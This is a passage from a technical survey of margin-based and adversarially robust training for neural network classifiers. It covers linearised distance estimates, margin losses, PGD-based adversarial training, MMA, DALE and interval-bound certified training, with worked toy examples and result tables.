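This is the linearised distance. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so the formula gives the true distance, |w·x + b|/‖w‖∗. Elsayed and colleagues base their training loss on this estimate and note that Huang and colleagues derived the same formula independently in 2015.

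Unlike the output margin, the estimate doesn't depend on the scale of the score. Multiplying g by 1,000 also multiplies its gradient by 1,000, and the two factors cancel. In a ReLU network, the formula extends the linear piece that contains x over the whole input space. The estimate is exact if the ball around x whose radius is the estimated distance lies entirely inside that piece.

### Errors in both directions

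The network

g(x) = 1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.9)

has one input and one hidden neuron. At a training point at 0, the neuron is off, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. The linearised distance is 1/0, or infinity, but the score reaches zero at x = 1. The boundary could also be much closer. If the 10 becomes 1,000 and the 0.9 becomes 0.001, the boundary moves to 0.002 and the estimate is still infinite. A penalty based on this estimate is zero in both cases, so it gives training no reason to move the boundary.

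A zero gradient is an extreme case, but the estimated distance is also too large whenever the score is flatter at the training point than on the way to the boundary. If the score is steeper there, the estimate is too small. For example, g(x) = 1 − x + max(0, 1 − 10x) has a score of 2 and a slope of −11 at x = 0, so the estimate is 2/11 ≈ 0.18. But the slope changes to −1 at x = 0.1, and the boundary is again at x = 1.

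*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) combines the estimate with the distance from x to the edge of its linear piece. The smaller of the two is a guaranteed lower bound on the input margin, because the score is linear within that distance and does not reach zero. For the one-neuron network, the edge is 0.9 from the training point, so the guaranteed margin is 0.9, while the true margin is 1. But ordinary training leaves the linear pieces too small for the bound to be of much use, and penalizing only the distance to the decision boundary did not give good guarantees.

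*Neural Expansion* (2026) also accounts for the approximation error. It writes the score along a fixed direction as a linear approximation plus a remainder, and derives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in that direction. The bound subtracts the size of the remainder from the output margin before dividing by the size of the slope. For the one-neuron network, the remainder at the boundary is −1, so the subtraction leaves zero. The theorem also excludes this case because it assumes a nonzero slope.

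Measurements on trained networks show errors of both kinds. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared the formula with calculated distances to the closest boundary point. The formula's values were much too low, except for points within 0.01 of the boundary. Moving along the gradient direction until the label changed gave a much better estimate.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared the formula with a version of DeepFool, which repeats the linearisation from each new point until it reaches the boundary. The formula was again accurate only for very small margins, but for all ten networks trained on one task, the average estimate was too high. DeepFool ends at a point on the boundary, so its distance cannot be below the true margin, and any estimate above that distance must be too high.

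### A loss built on the estimate

For two classes, the loss of Elsayed and colleagues at a training point x with label y is

max(0, ε − y g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖∗).

A correctly classified point at an estimated distance d from the boundary has a loss of ε − d, or zero if d is at least ε. A misclassified point has a loss of ε + d, because the boundary has to move d to reach the point and another ε to give it the required margin. With more than two classes, the method computes this loss against each incorrect class and takes either the largest value or the sum.

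The same loss can be applied to hidden layers by replacing x with a layer's output h and taking the gradient with respect to h. The total loss is the sum of the shortfalls at all the chosen layers. As with kernel machines, however, a distance between hidden representations is not a distance between inputs.

Since the loss already contains a gradient with respect to the input, gradient descent on it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Elsayed and colleagues therefore recompute ‖∇g(x)‖∗ at every step but treat it as a constant when they update the weights. This saved a lot of memory, and on MNIST they found that it made little difference to accuracy.

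The shortcut can still push the weights in a useless direction. Take the linear classifier g(x) = wx with w > 0, a + point at x = 3 and ε = 4. The estimated distance is 3w/w = 3 for every w, so its derivative with respect to w is zero and changing w cannot help. Holding the denominator constant gives a derivative of 3/w instead, so training keeps raising w even though the boundary stays at 0.

Elsayed and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which changes the estimate for the one-neuron network from infinity to a million. They also capped the loss for stability and added some cross-entropy, the usual training loss for networks. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

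The target distances in these experiments were far too large to act as a required margin. On CIFAR-10, the target ε was 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 at every chosen layer, including the input. The average estimated distance at the input reached only about 100 on test images, compared with about 70 for a network trained with cross-entropy. When no point reaches the target, the loss at every point is ε minus the estimated distance, so reducing the total loss raises the average estimated distance rather than the minimum.

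### Accuracy, noisy labels and simple attacks

The experiments covered three image collections. For MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on 55,000 digits. With the full training set and correct labels, the margin loss and cross-entropy both reached a test accuracy of 99.4%. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the L2 margin loss reached 96.4%, cross-entropy reached 93.9%, and the L∞ margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy. With only 68 training images, the L∞ version beat cross-entropy by about 3.7 percentage points.

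The CIFAR-10 experiments used a 58-layer network and applied the large-margin loss at five layers. The L2 and L∞ versions of the loss beat cross-entropy by 4 to 10 points across the range of label noise, and the L1 version beat it by 2.5 points when the training set was cut to 5% or 1% of its normal size.

These are gains in accuracy on new images, and the noisy-label result implies that the network did not meet the large-margin requirement. To meet it, the network would have to reproduce every wrong label in the training set. A network that classifies 96.4% of test images correctly almost certainly assigns most of the mislabelled training images to their true class.

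The tests with perturbed images are closer to the requirement. Elsayed and colleagues used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss according to its gradient at the original image. The iterative version takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the results were:

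- On MNIST, the best margin network classified 90% of the images correctly and the cross-entropy network 67%, when the attack used a separate cross-entropy network to find the perturbations.
- On CIFAR-10, the L1 margin network was about 14 points better than cross-entropy under an attack of the same kind.
- On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the L1 margin network scored 44% and the cross-entropy network 33% under FGSM attacks computed on the networks themselves. Both had an accuracy of about 78% on unperturbed images.

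Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

FGSM is a weak test of this loss because it relies on the same gradient as the estimate. For a linear classifier, FGSM succeeds exactly when the perturbation is larger than the linearised L∞ distance. At the training point of the one-neuron network, the estimate is infinite because the gradient is zero, so neither FGSM nor its iterative version can move from that point. Training that flattens the score around the training points could therefore increase the estimated distance and improve the FGSM results without moving the boundary.

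Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, later tested the loss of Elsayed and colleagues against stronger attacks. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with this loss and allowed L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Under APGD-CE, an improved iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss, the network's accuracy was 14.29%. Under AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, accuracy fell to 0%, the same as for ordinary training.

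Brooks and colleagues applied the loss only at the input and only against the strongest rival class. Their result shows that penalizing the linearised distance at the input can leave an adversarial example near every test image. It does not cover the version that applies the loss at hidden layers, which was more robust in the original experiments.

### Margins in the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier on the feature vector φ(x) produced by the earlier layers, so the distance to the boundary can be computed exactly in this feature space. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or, 2020) uses this distance because linearisation at the input quickly loses accuracy away from the boundary.

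Training can enlarge this distance just by scaling up the feature vectors. Weinstein and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the length of the longest feature vector in the current batch of training points. In practice, they add the penalty ‖w‖²‖φ_max‖² to the cross-entropy for each training point. Here w is the difference between the last-layer weights of the correct class and those of the highest-scoring other class, and φ_max is that longest feature vector.

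The penalty brought small gains in accuracy. One network improved from 82.51% to 83.52% on CIFAR-100, and another from 71.17% to 71.44% on ImageNet. Accuracy also rose slightly on six language tasks. Weinstein and colleagues report no tests with adversarial examples.

Fixing the scale of the features does not secure an input margin. Suppose a + point is at 3, a − point is at −3, and the network has the single feature

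φ(x) = 1000(x − 2.999), clipped to lie between −1 and 1,

which two ReLU neurons can compute. The features of the two points are 1 and −1. If the score is φ itself, both points are a distance 1 from the boundary in feature space, which is the largest possible value for features of length at most 1. But the boundary in input space is at 2.999, only 0.001 from the + point, although a margin of 3 is possible.

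Enforcing the margin also requires a limit on how far a small input change can move the features. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) describes an earlier method that forces the middle layers to be contractions, meaning that they cannot increase distances. Even without such a limit, margins in the last layer and the output remained popular for their accuracy, particularly in face recognition.

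### Points on the boundary

Another option is to find points where the score really is zero and move those. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, start from some point p and repeatedly replace it with

p − g(p)∇g(p)/‖∇g(p)‖².

This is a Newton step, which moves to the point where the linear approximation reaches zero. The length of the first step is exactly the linearised L2 distance, so the method of Elsayed and colleagues roughly corresponds to stopping after one step. Further steps correct the linear approximation's error. For the one-neuron network, the search fails if it starts at x = 0, where the gradient is zero, but it reaches the boundary in one step from x = 0.95.

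When a small change in the weights moves the boundary, a similar formula describes how a boundary point p has to move to stay on it. Training can therefore push p away from a correctly classified training point until the two are at least ε apart. For their robustness experiments, Atzmon and colleagues found p with a different method, which searches along a line and narrows in on the point where the score is zero.

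While revising the paper, they discovered that their test had been too weak. A ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 with their method was 79.74% accurate under an iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss, at an L∞ perturbation of 0.031. Accuracy was only 43.17% when the attack instead targeted the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score. They attribute the weakness to large gradients near the boundary. Networks of the same type trained adversarially, on the worst inputs a search can find, were 47% to 51% accurate under the second attack. On a smaller network, the two approaches performed about equally.

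Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, object that the sampled point isn't the closest one on the boundary, so moving it away need not increase the margin. Their own method, DyART, searches for the closest boundary point, x̂, and uses an exact formula for how the margin responds to the weights. If a small update raises the score at x̂ by a, the boundary moves away from a + point by

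a/‖∇g(x̂)‖∗.

In the one-neuron network, x̂ is 1 and the slope there is −10. Raising the constant from 1 to 1.1 raises the score at x̂ by 0.1, so the boundary moves by 0.1/10 = 0.01, to 1.01. This calculation uses the slope at x̂, so the zero gradient at the training point no longer affects it.

The formula also needs no second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues treat the gradient norm as a constant when they differentiate g/‖∇g‖∗ with respect to the weights. The term this leaves out is proportional to g, which is zero at x̂, so the shortcut is correct at the boundary, though not at the training point.

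DyART also replaces the linear penalty with an exponential one, so that points with the smallest margins count most. It ignores misclassified points, so the model first needs a period of ordinary training. To reduce the computation needed to find x̂, DyART smooths the boundary between the correct class and the other classes. The search method, FAB, repeats the linearisation much as DeepFool does. It may stop at a point that is only locally the closest, in which case the true margin is smaller than the estimate.

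Brooks and colleagues added several of these components to the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. For each variant, they report the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE:

| Training method | Unperturbed images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of Elsayed and colleagues | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| + initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
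| + initial ordinary training and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| + FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| + FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The variant with the exponential penalty looks the most robust under APGD-CE, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under AutoAttack. More accurate distances did not help either, which is not too surprising. When the distance is below the target, the update from the linear penalty depends on the derivative of the distance with respect to the weights, not on the size of the penalty, so a more accurate distance with a poor derivative still moves the boundary badly.

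Brooks and colleagues suspect that the correct derivative explains DyART's result under AutoAttack. This is plausible, but they did not test all of DyART's other components together without it, and they used only one architecture and one dataset. Training for robustness with DyART also reduced ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Later work on robustness therefore kept searching for nearby boundary points but stopped using a single linearisation at the training point as a training target. The linearised distance is still used as a measurement that takes little compute, for example in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), which relates margins to test accuracy.

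## Training experiments that search for violated constraints

A training algorithm can also search each ball for an input that violates the requirement and then correct the classifier there. This is a form of constraint generation, which Chen and colleagues used for their rule-based classifiers. The algorithm satisfies the constraints found so far, searches for a new violation, adds it as a constraint, and repeats until the search finds none.

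### When constraint generation succeeds

The method always ends when there are finitely many constraints. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) use it to solve a large linear programme when searching for an adversarial example near an image. They begin with only the programme's equations, solve, add whichever inequalities the solution violates and solve again. In the worst case they add every inequality, so the final answer is always correct. In practice a small fraction of the inequalities is enough, and the time per image falls from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

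Suppose the parameters stay within a bounded set, and moving them by a distance r changes the score of any input in the balls by at most Kr. Then the method can find violations larger than τ in only finitely many rounds, even though there are infinitely many constraints. If a setting violates a constraint by more than τ, every later setting must satisfy that constraint, so it must be more than τ/K away. A bounded set has room for only finitely many settings that far apart. After finitely many rounds, either no violation larger than τ remains, or the collected constraints have no solution, which proves that the requirement is impossible.

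This argument needs an exact search for the worst violation and a solver that finds parameters satisfying all the constraints found so far whenever such parameters exist. Convex problems have such solvers, which is why Awasthi and colleagues could enforce L2 margins on quadratic classifiers in a similar way. The number of rounds can still be very large, because the number of settings that fit into the bounded set grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

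### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the neural-network version of this idea standard. Their adversarial training tries to

minimize the average over the data of the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The search for the maximum uses projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ ball, PGD is the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), started from a random input in the ball. After each step, it moves any coordinate outside the ball back to the edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each in a ball of radius 8. Training then updates the weights with one gradient step on each batch of perturbed images.

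None of the conditions for convergence holds here. PGD can miss the worst input, and the problem is not convex in the weights. Training takes a single step instead of looking for weights that satisfy the constraints found so far. It also discards the perturbed images, so a later update can bring back an old violation.

*A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) stays closer to the original method. Its algorithm starts from a trained network and a set of adversarial examples, and it keeps a set of linear constraints, called cuts, and a pool of candidate solutions. But it stops after a preset number of rounds, so violations may remain.

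### What a gradient step at the worst input does

Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for updating the weights with the gradient at the worst input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem for a closed and bounded set of perturbations and a loss that is convex and smooth in the parameters. Under these conditions, the gradient at a worst input is a subgradient (a generalization of the slope to functions with kinks) of the worst-case loss.

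Even when all these conditions hold, one step along a subgradient can increase the largest loss in a ball. Suppose two inputs in the ball have losses 1 + 2p + q and 1 − 2p + q, where p and q are weights that start at 0. Both losses are then 1, and the two inputs tie for the largest loss. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first input moves p to −0.2 and q to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. Lowering q alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

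Methods for convex problems handle this by shrinking their steps over time. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes another remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which collects several adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example above, equal weights cancel the two effects on p and leave only the useful change to q.

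A search that stops at the wrong input can also stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) covers a version of the theorem for non-smooth functions, but that version still requires a truly worst input. With any other input, the computed gradient may be zero.

The one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.9) shows how PGD can miss a violation. Take a + point at 0, ε = 1.2 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − g(x)). The loss is 3 at x = 1.2, but both the loss and its gradient are zero at every input up to 0.9. PGD therefore finds the violation only if its random start lies above 0.9, which happens one time in eight. Twenty random starts would find it with a probability of about 93%. But if x is replaced by the smallest of ten coordinates, a start must exceed 0.9 in all ten, which happens about one time in a billion.

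Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions fail for their networks, which have kinks and are trained on only approximate worst inputs, so they rely on experiments instead. The loss on the perturbed images fell steadily during training, although PGD chose those images. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The runs ended at many different inputs, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers.

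From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does. The result is reasonable evidence about gradient-based attackers, but much weaker evidence about whether the classifier meets the requirement, because 100,000 starts cover almost none of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. They say that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could exist.

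### Networks fitted to one search

An adversarial example proves that a constraint is violated, but a search can miss examples that exist, so a network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A stronger search can lower that bound. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 50.0% under the seven-step search used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

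A network can also become robust to one particular search method. Bastani and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network for classifying MNIST digits. They used the search method from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 work and their own linear programme, which finds the nearest adversarial example within the linear piece that contains the image. They continued training LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from one method or the other, then tested each network with both. The table gives the share of test images for which each search found an adversarial example within 20 brightness levels in L∞.

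| Network | 2013 search | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on examples from the 2013 search | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on examples from the linear programme | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on the 2013 search's examples cut the violations that this search could find by a quarter, but cut those found by the linear programme by less than 3%. The 5.03% figure is only a lower bound on the true share, because the linear programme covers a single linear piece and a single wrong label. On the original network, FGSM, which takes one large step, found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test images, so testing with FGSM alone would have made LeNet seem almost perfectly robust.

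Training on FGSM examples can fail badly for the same reason. In a comparison by Robey and colleagues, an MNIST network trained this way was 98.1% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.3, but only 13.0% under ten steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbed images that the network can learn to recognize them. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear throughout the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same inputs as PGD.

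A good search does not help if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. This fits with what Kim and colleagues found, that classifying data with a sizeable margin can take many more parameters than just classifying it correctly.

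### A separate ε for each point

Adversarial training normally uses the same radius ε for every point throughout training. *MMA Training* (max-margin adversarial; Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead adjusts the radius to each point's current margin. It searches for the nearest input that the classifier mislabels and lowers the loss there.

To see why this raises the margin, take a + point with margin r, and suppose that exactly one input at distance r has a score of zero and all other inputs within distance r have positive scores. Suppose also that a small change to the weights raises the scores at and near that input, and is too small to bring any of the other scores down to zero. Every input within distance r then has a positive score, so the boundary is more than r away. DyART's formula also gives the size of the movement, whereas MMA training uses only the direction of the update.

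The argument fails if there are two nearest boundary inputs. With g(x) = 1 − x² + θx and a + point at 0, the boundary is at −1 and 1 when θ = 0. Raising θ to 0.1 raises the score at 1 and moves the boundary there out to about 1.05, but it also moves the boundary on the other side in to about −0.95, so the margin shrinks. Ding and colleagues assume in their theorem that the nearest input is unique.

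Finding the nearest boundary input exactly is intractable for a network, so MMA training approximates it. The method stores a radius for each training point. For a correctly classified point, it runs PGD within the stored radius to get a direction, then searches along that direction for the place where the predicted label changes. The distance to that place becomes the new radius. If the new radius is below a cap d_max, the method trains on the boundary input it found. It trains on misclassified points in the ordinary way.

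As with DeepFool, the stored radius can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it, apart from numerical error. Ding and colleagues found that training only on boundary inputs made the loss very flat around the images, which weakened PGD, so they gave a third of the weight to the loss on the unperturbed images.

In its ideal form, the method takes every correctly classified point whose margin is below d_max, sums the differences between d_max and those margins, adds a loss for misclassified points, and minimizes the total. The total is zero exactly when every point has the right label and a margin of at least d_max, which is the large-margin requirement with ε = d_max. When the total cannot reach zero, the method raises the average margin, with each margin capped at d_max, and may leave some points very close to the boundary.

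### When a fixed ε raises the margin

Training with a fixed ε does not always push the boundary away from a training point x. Let s be the lowest value of y g(x + δ) in the ball of radius ε around x. If an update raises the minimum above s, every input with a value of s or less is then more than ε away from x.

If ε is smaller than the margin, s is positive. On a path from the training point to the boundary, the value has to fall to s before it reaches zero, so the distance to the nearest input with value s is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises this bound. If ε equals the margin, s is zero and the update raises the margin itself. If ε is larger than the margin, s is negative and the nearest input with value s lies beyond the boundary. The update raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the boundary can still move closer to the training point.

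This can happen even with a linear classifier. If g(x) = 1 − x, the boundary is at 1, so a + point at 0 has a margin of 1. With ε = 2, the lowest score in the ball around that point is −1, at x = 2. Updating the classifier to g(x) = 0.5 − 0.625x raises the lowest score to −0.75, as adversarial training is meant to do, but it also moves the boundary to 0.8, which reduces the margin to 0.8.

This is a problem because the points without the guarantee are exactly those that violate the requirement. One remedy is to start with a small ε and increase it during training. Ding and colleagues compared the approaches on CIFAR-10 using the L∞ norm. They counted an image as correct only if the network still classified it correctly after each of 320 PGD runs, ten on the network itself and the rest on other networks. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that separates the objective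 into an accuracy term and a robustness term.

| Training method | Unperturbed images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| ε rising to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
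| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

With ε fixed at 24/255, the network did little better than guessing among the ten classes. When ε rose gradually from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training set), training worked, as the theory suggests. MMA training was much less sensitive to its cap. Even with d_max = 32/255, a margin far larger than any of the networks reached on most images, the MMA-trained network still classified 84.36% of unperturbed images correctly. But TRADES was clearly better at 8/255, so separate radii are not the only way to improve on a fixed ε.

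Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, which bear more directly on the requirement than test accuracy does. They estimated each L2 margin with a 1,000-step search. After adversarial training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while some others had margins well above 2.5. MMA training with a cap of 3.0 reduced the share below 0.05 to 20.4%. The search can overestimate a margin but not underestimate it, so the true shares could be higher. Both networks therefore violated the requirement on a large part of the training set, even for an ε fifty times smaller than the one used in adversarial training.

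### Replacing the worst input with a distribution

Robey and colleagues return to the semi-infinite programme and change both the search and the objective. They minimize the average worst-case loss to make the classifier robust, and constrain ordinary accuracy by requiring the average loss on unperturbed inputs to be at most a fixed limit c.

As in the support vector machine, each constraint gets a multiplier. There is one constraint for every perturbation of every input. For each input, the multipliers are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over its perturbations. The search for the worst perturbation becomes a search for the distribution with the highest average loss. This problem is linear in the distribution, however irregular the network is.

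Robey and colleagues derive a solution in which the probability density over perturbations is proportional to how far the loss exceeds a threshold, and zero where the loss is below it. They conclude that training does not need to find the worst perturbation. This conclusion needs some care because, if a single perturbation is strictly the worst, the average loss under any density is below the maximum and can only approach it.

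For example, suppose the loss at a perturbation δ between 0 and 1 is δ. With a threshold of 0, the average loss under the density is 2/3, while the maximum is 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the average to about 0.97, but the density then covers only a tenth of the interval. Getting close to the maximum still requires finding the region where the loss is highest, which is as hard as before in a high-dimensional ball.

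The practical algorithm, DALE (dual adversarial learning), uses a threshold of 0 because the correct threshold is unknown. It draws perturbations with Langevin sampling, which takes gradient steps similar to PGD's but adds random noise to each one. Another multiplier sets the weight of the loss on unperturbed images. It grows when that loss is above c, shifting the emphasis of training toward ordinary accuracy, and shrinks when the loss is below c, shifting the emphasis toward the perturbed images.

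They tested DALE on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training method | Unperturbed images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, c = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

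At c = 0.8, DALE was modestly more accurate than PGD training and TRADES on both attacked and unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues attribute much of DALE's robustness to adjusting the multiplier during training, but their results only partly support this. The version with a fixed weight of 0.1 was more accurate on both kinds of images than the adjusted version with c = 0.5. At c = 0.8, the adjusted version was 0.6 points more accurate than the fixed-weight version on attacked images but 1.4 points less accurate on unperturbed ones.

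The main comparison also uses only FGSM and PGD. Brooks and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack show that a classifier can score well under one iterative attack and still have almost no robustness. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry, Ding and Robey and their colleagues date from 2017 to 2021. They are useful for comparing the methods, but their results are not current records.

Robey and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, solving the problem with multipliers comes close to solving the original constrained problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this theory again in a chapter on semi-infinite constrained learning. The guarantee concerns average losses, so a network can have a low average worst-case loss and still have adversarial examples in many of the balls.

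### Constraints on almost every data point

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on an average with a limit on each data point. They minimize an average loss while requiring another loss to stay below a threshold with probability one over the data distribution. Since training uses only a sample, they ask how well a solution that satisfies the constraints on the sample approximates a solution of the full problem.

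The problem is difficult because a rare data point can determine the answer. In their example, the goal is to choose θ as close to 1 as possible while keeping θ ≤ x for almost every x drawn from a distribution on [0, 1]. If the distribution extends down to 0, the correct answer is θ = 0, but a finite sample gives the smallest x in the sample.

The smallest of a million uniform draws of x is typically around 0.000001. But if the probability of drawing a value below x shrinks like e^(−1/x) near zero, the smallest of a million draws is still about 0.07, and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1 over the logarithm of the sample size. In both cases, a new draw violates the constraint by falling below the sample's minimum only about once in a million times, so a solution can satisfy the constraint for almost all new data and still be far from the correct answer.

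Boero and colleagues rule out such slow learning by assuming the multipliers are bounded. A data point's multiplier measures how strongly its constraint affects the solution, relative to how likely the point is to appear in a sample. If no multiplier exceeds γ, the error in the problem's optimal value is at most a combination of ordinary sampling errors, with the constraint's error multiplied by γ. For convex problems, the solution from the sample is then nearly optimal and satisfies the constraint on all but a small share of new data. Neural networks have an additional error, which depends on how well a single network can approximate an average of several and does not shrink with more data.

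When the multipliers are not bounded, one can cap them at γ during training. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to letting points exceed the threshold with a penalty of γ per unit of excess, as in the soft-margin support vector machine. The cap makes learning from samples easier, but some constraints may no longer hold.

The main experiment trains a classifier to predict whether a workflow of several language-model agents will solve a given coding problem, and does not involve balls around inputs. The problems come from two collections, MBPP and the less common HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method raised accuracy on HumanEval problems by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP problems by 0.7%. With the uncapped method, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5, whereas ordinary training left some with much higher losses.

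Applying this theory to the large-margin requirement would mean constraining the worst-case loss in each ball. Limiting that loss for almost every data point would then protect new inputs as well as training points. But checking the limit at even one point would again require finding the worst input in a ball.

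## Training methods that come with a proof

A search for the worst input in an ε-ball can miss it. Certified training instead computes a provable lower bound on the score of a + point over the whole ball. If this bound is positive, it is a certificate that no input in the ball changes the label. Each training point again needs only one inequality, as with a linear classifier, but for a network this inequality is stronger than the requirement, because the true minimum may still be positive when the bound is negative.

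### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows an L∞ ball through the network one layer at a time and computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the formulas for a layer whose inputs lie in a box with centre μ and radius r, where r has one entry per coordinate. A linear map Wz + b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU function never decreases, so applying it to both ends of each interval gives the new bounds.

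Take the network

g(x) = 1 + max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

and a + point at 1 with ε = 2, so that the ball runs from −1 to 3.

- The first neuron receives x + 1, which is between 0 and 4, and its output is also between 0 and 4.
- The second neuron receives x, which is between −1 and 3, and its output is between 0 and 3.
- The score is 1 plus the first output minus the second, so it is at least 1 + 0 − 3 = −2.

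The true minimum is 1, at x = −1, so the point meets the requirement, but IBP cannot prove it. The bound combines the first neuron's lowest output, at x = −1, with the second neuron's highest output, at x = 3, although no single input produces both. Around this training point, IBP can prove only radii below 1.

With a single linear layer, IBP is exact and gives the dual-norm formula for L∞. Errors arise when layers are stacked. Suppose eight linear layers each rotate a two-dimensional input by 45°. Together they return every input to where it started, but each rotation widens the box by a factor of √2, so the final box is 16 times as wide as it should be.

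IBP training computes the loss from lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and the other scores. This verified loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss in the ball, and gradient descent can reduce it. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the original 2019 version of the method had to raise ε gradually over hundreds of epochs to keep training stable.

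Training can improve the bound without changing the score. The network 2 − max(0, −x) agrees with g throughout the ball, but its neuron's input lies between −3 and 1 and its neuron's output between 0 and 1, so the interval bound is 2 − 1 = 1, which is exact. A bound that is loose on most networks can therefore be tight on networks trained with it, as happened with the boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein.

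### Tighter relaxations and the networks they train

A convex relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU function with a larger convex region that is easier to optimize over. IBP uses a box. A tighter region takes into account that the output depends on the input. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output never lies above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the second neuron of g, this means

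max(0, x) ≤ 3(x + 1)/4.

The first neuron is on throughout the ball and outputs x + 1. The score is therefore at least 1 + (x + 1) − 3(x + 1)/4 = 1 + (x + 1)/4, which is never below 1 in the ball. This proves the margin, and in this case the bound is exact.

On larger networks, such bounds usually leave a gap. Branch and bound can close it by splitting the problem according to whether an unstable neuron, one that can switch within the ball, is on or off. For g, one split at x = 0 is enough because the score is linear on each side, with a minimum of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. But each further split can double the number of cases.

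For L∞ balls, looser bounds often train better networks than tighter ones, even though they reject more weights that meet the requirement. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that the loosest relaxations have outperformed tighter ones, and attributes this to their being smoother and more continuous. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it benefits from a bound that changes gradually with the weights, even if the bound is less accurate.

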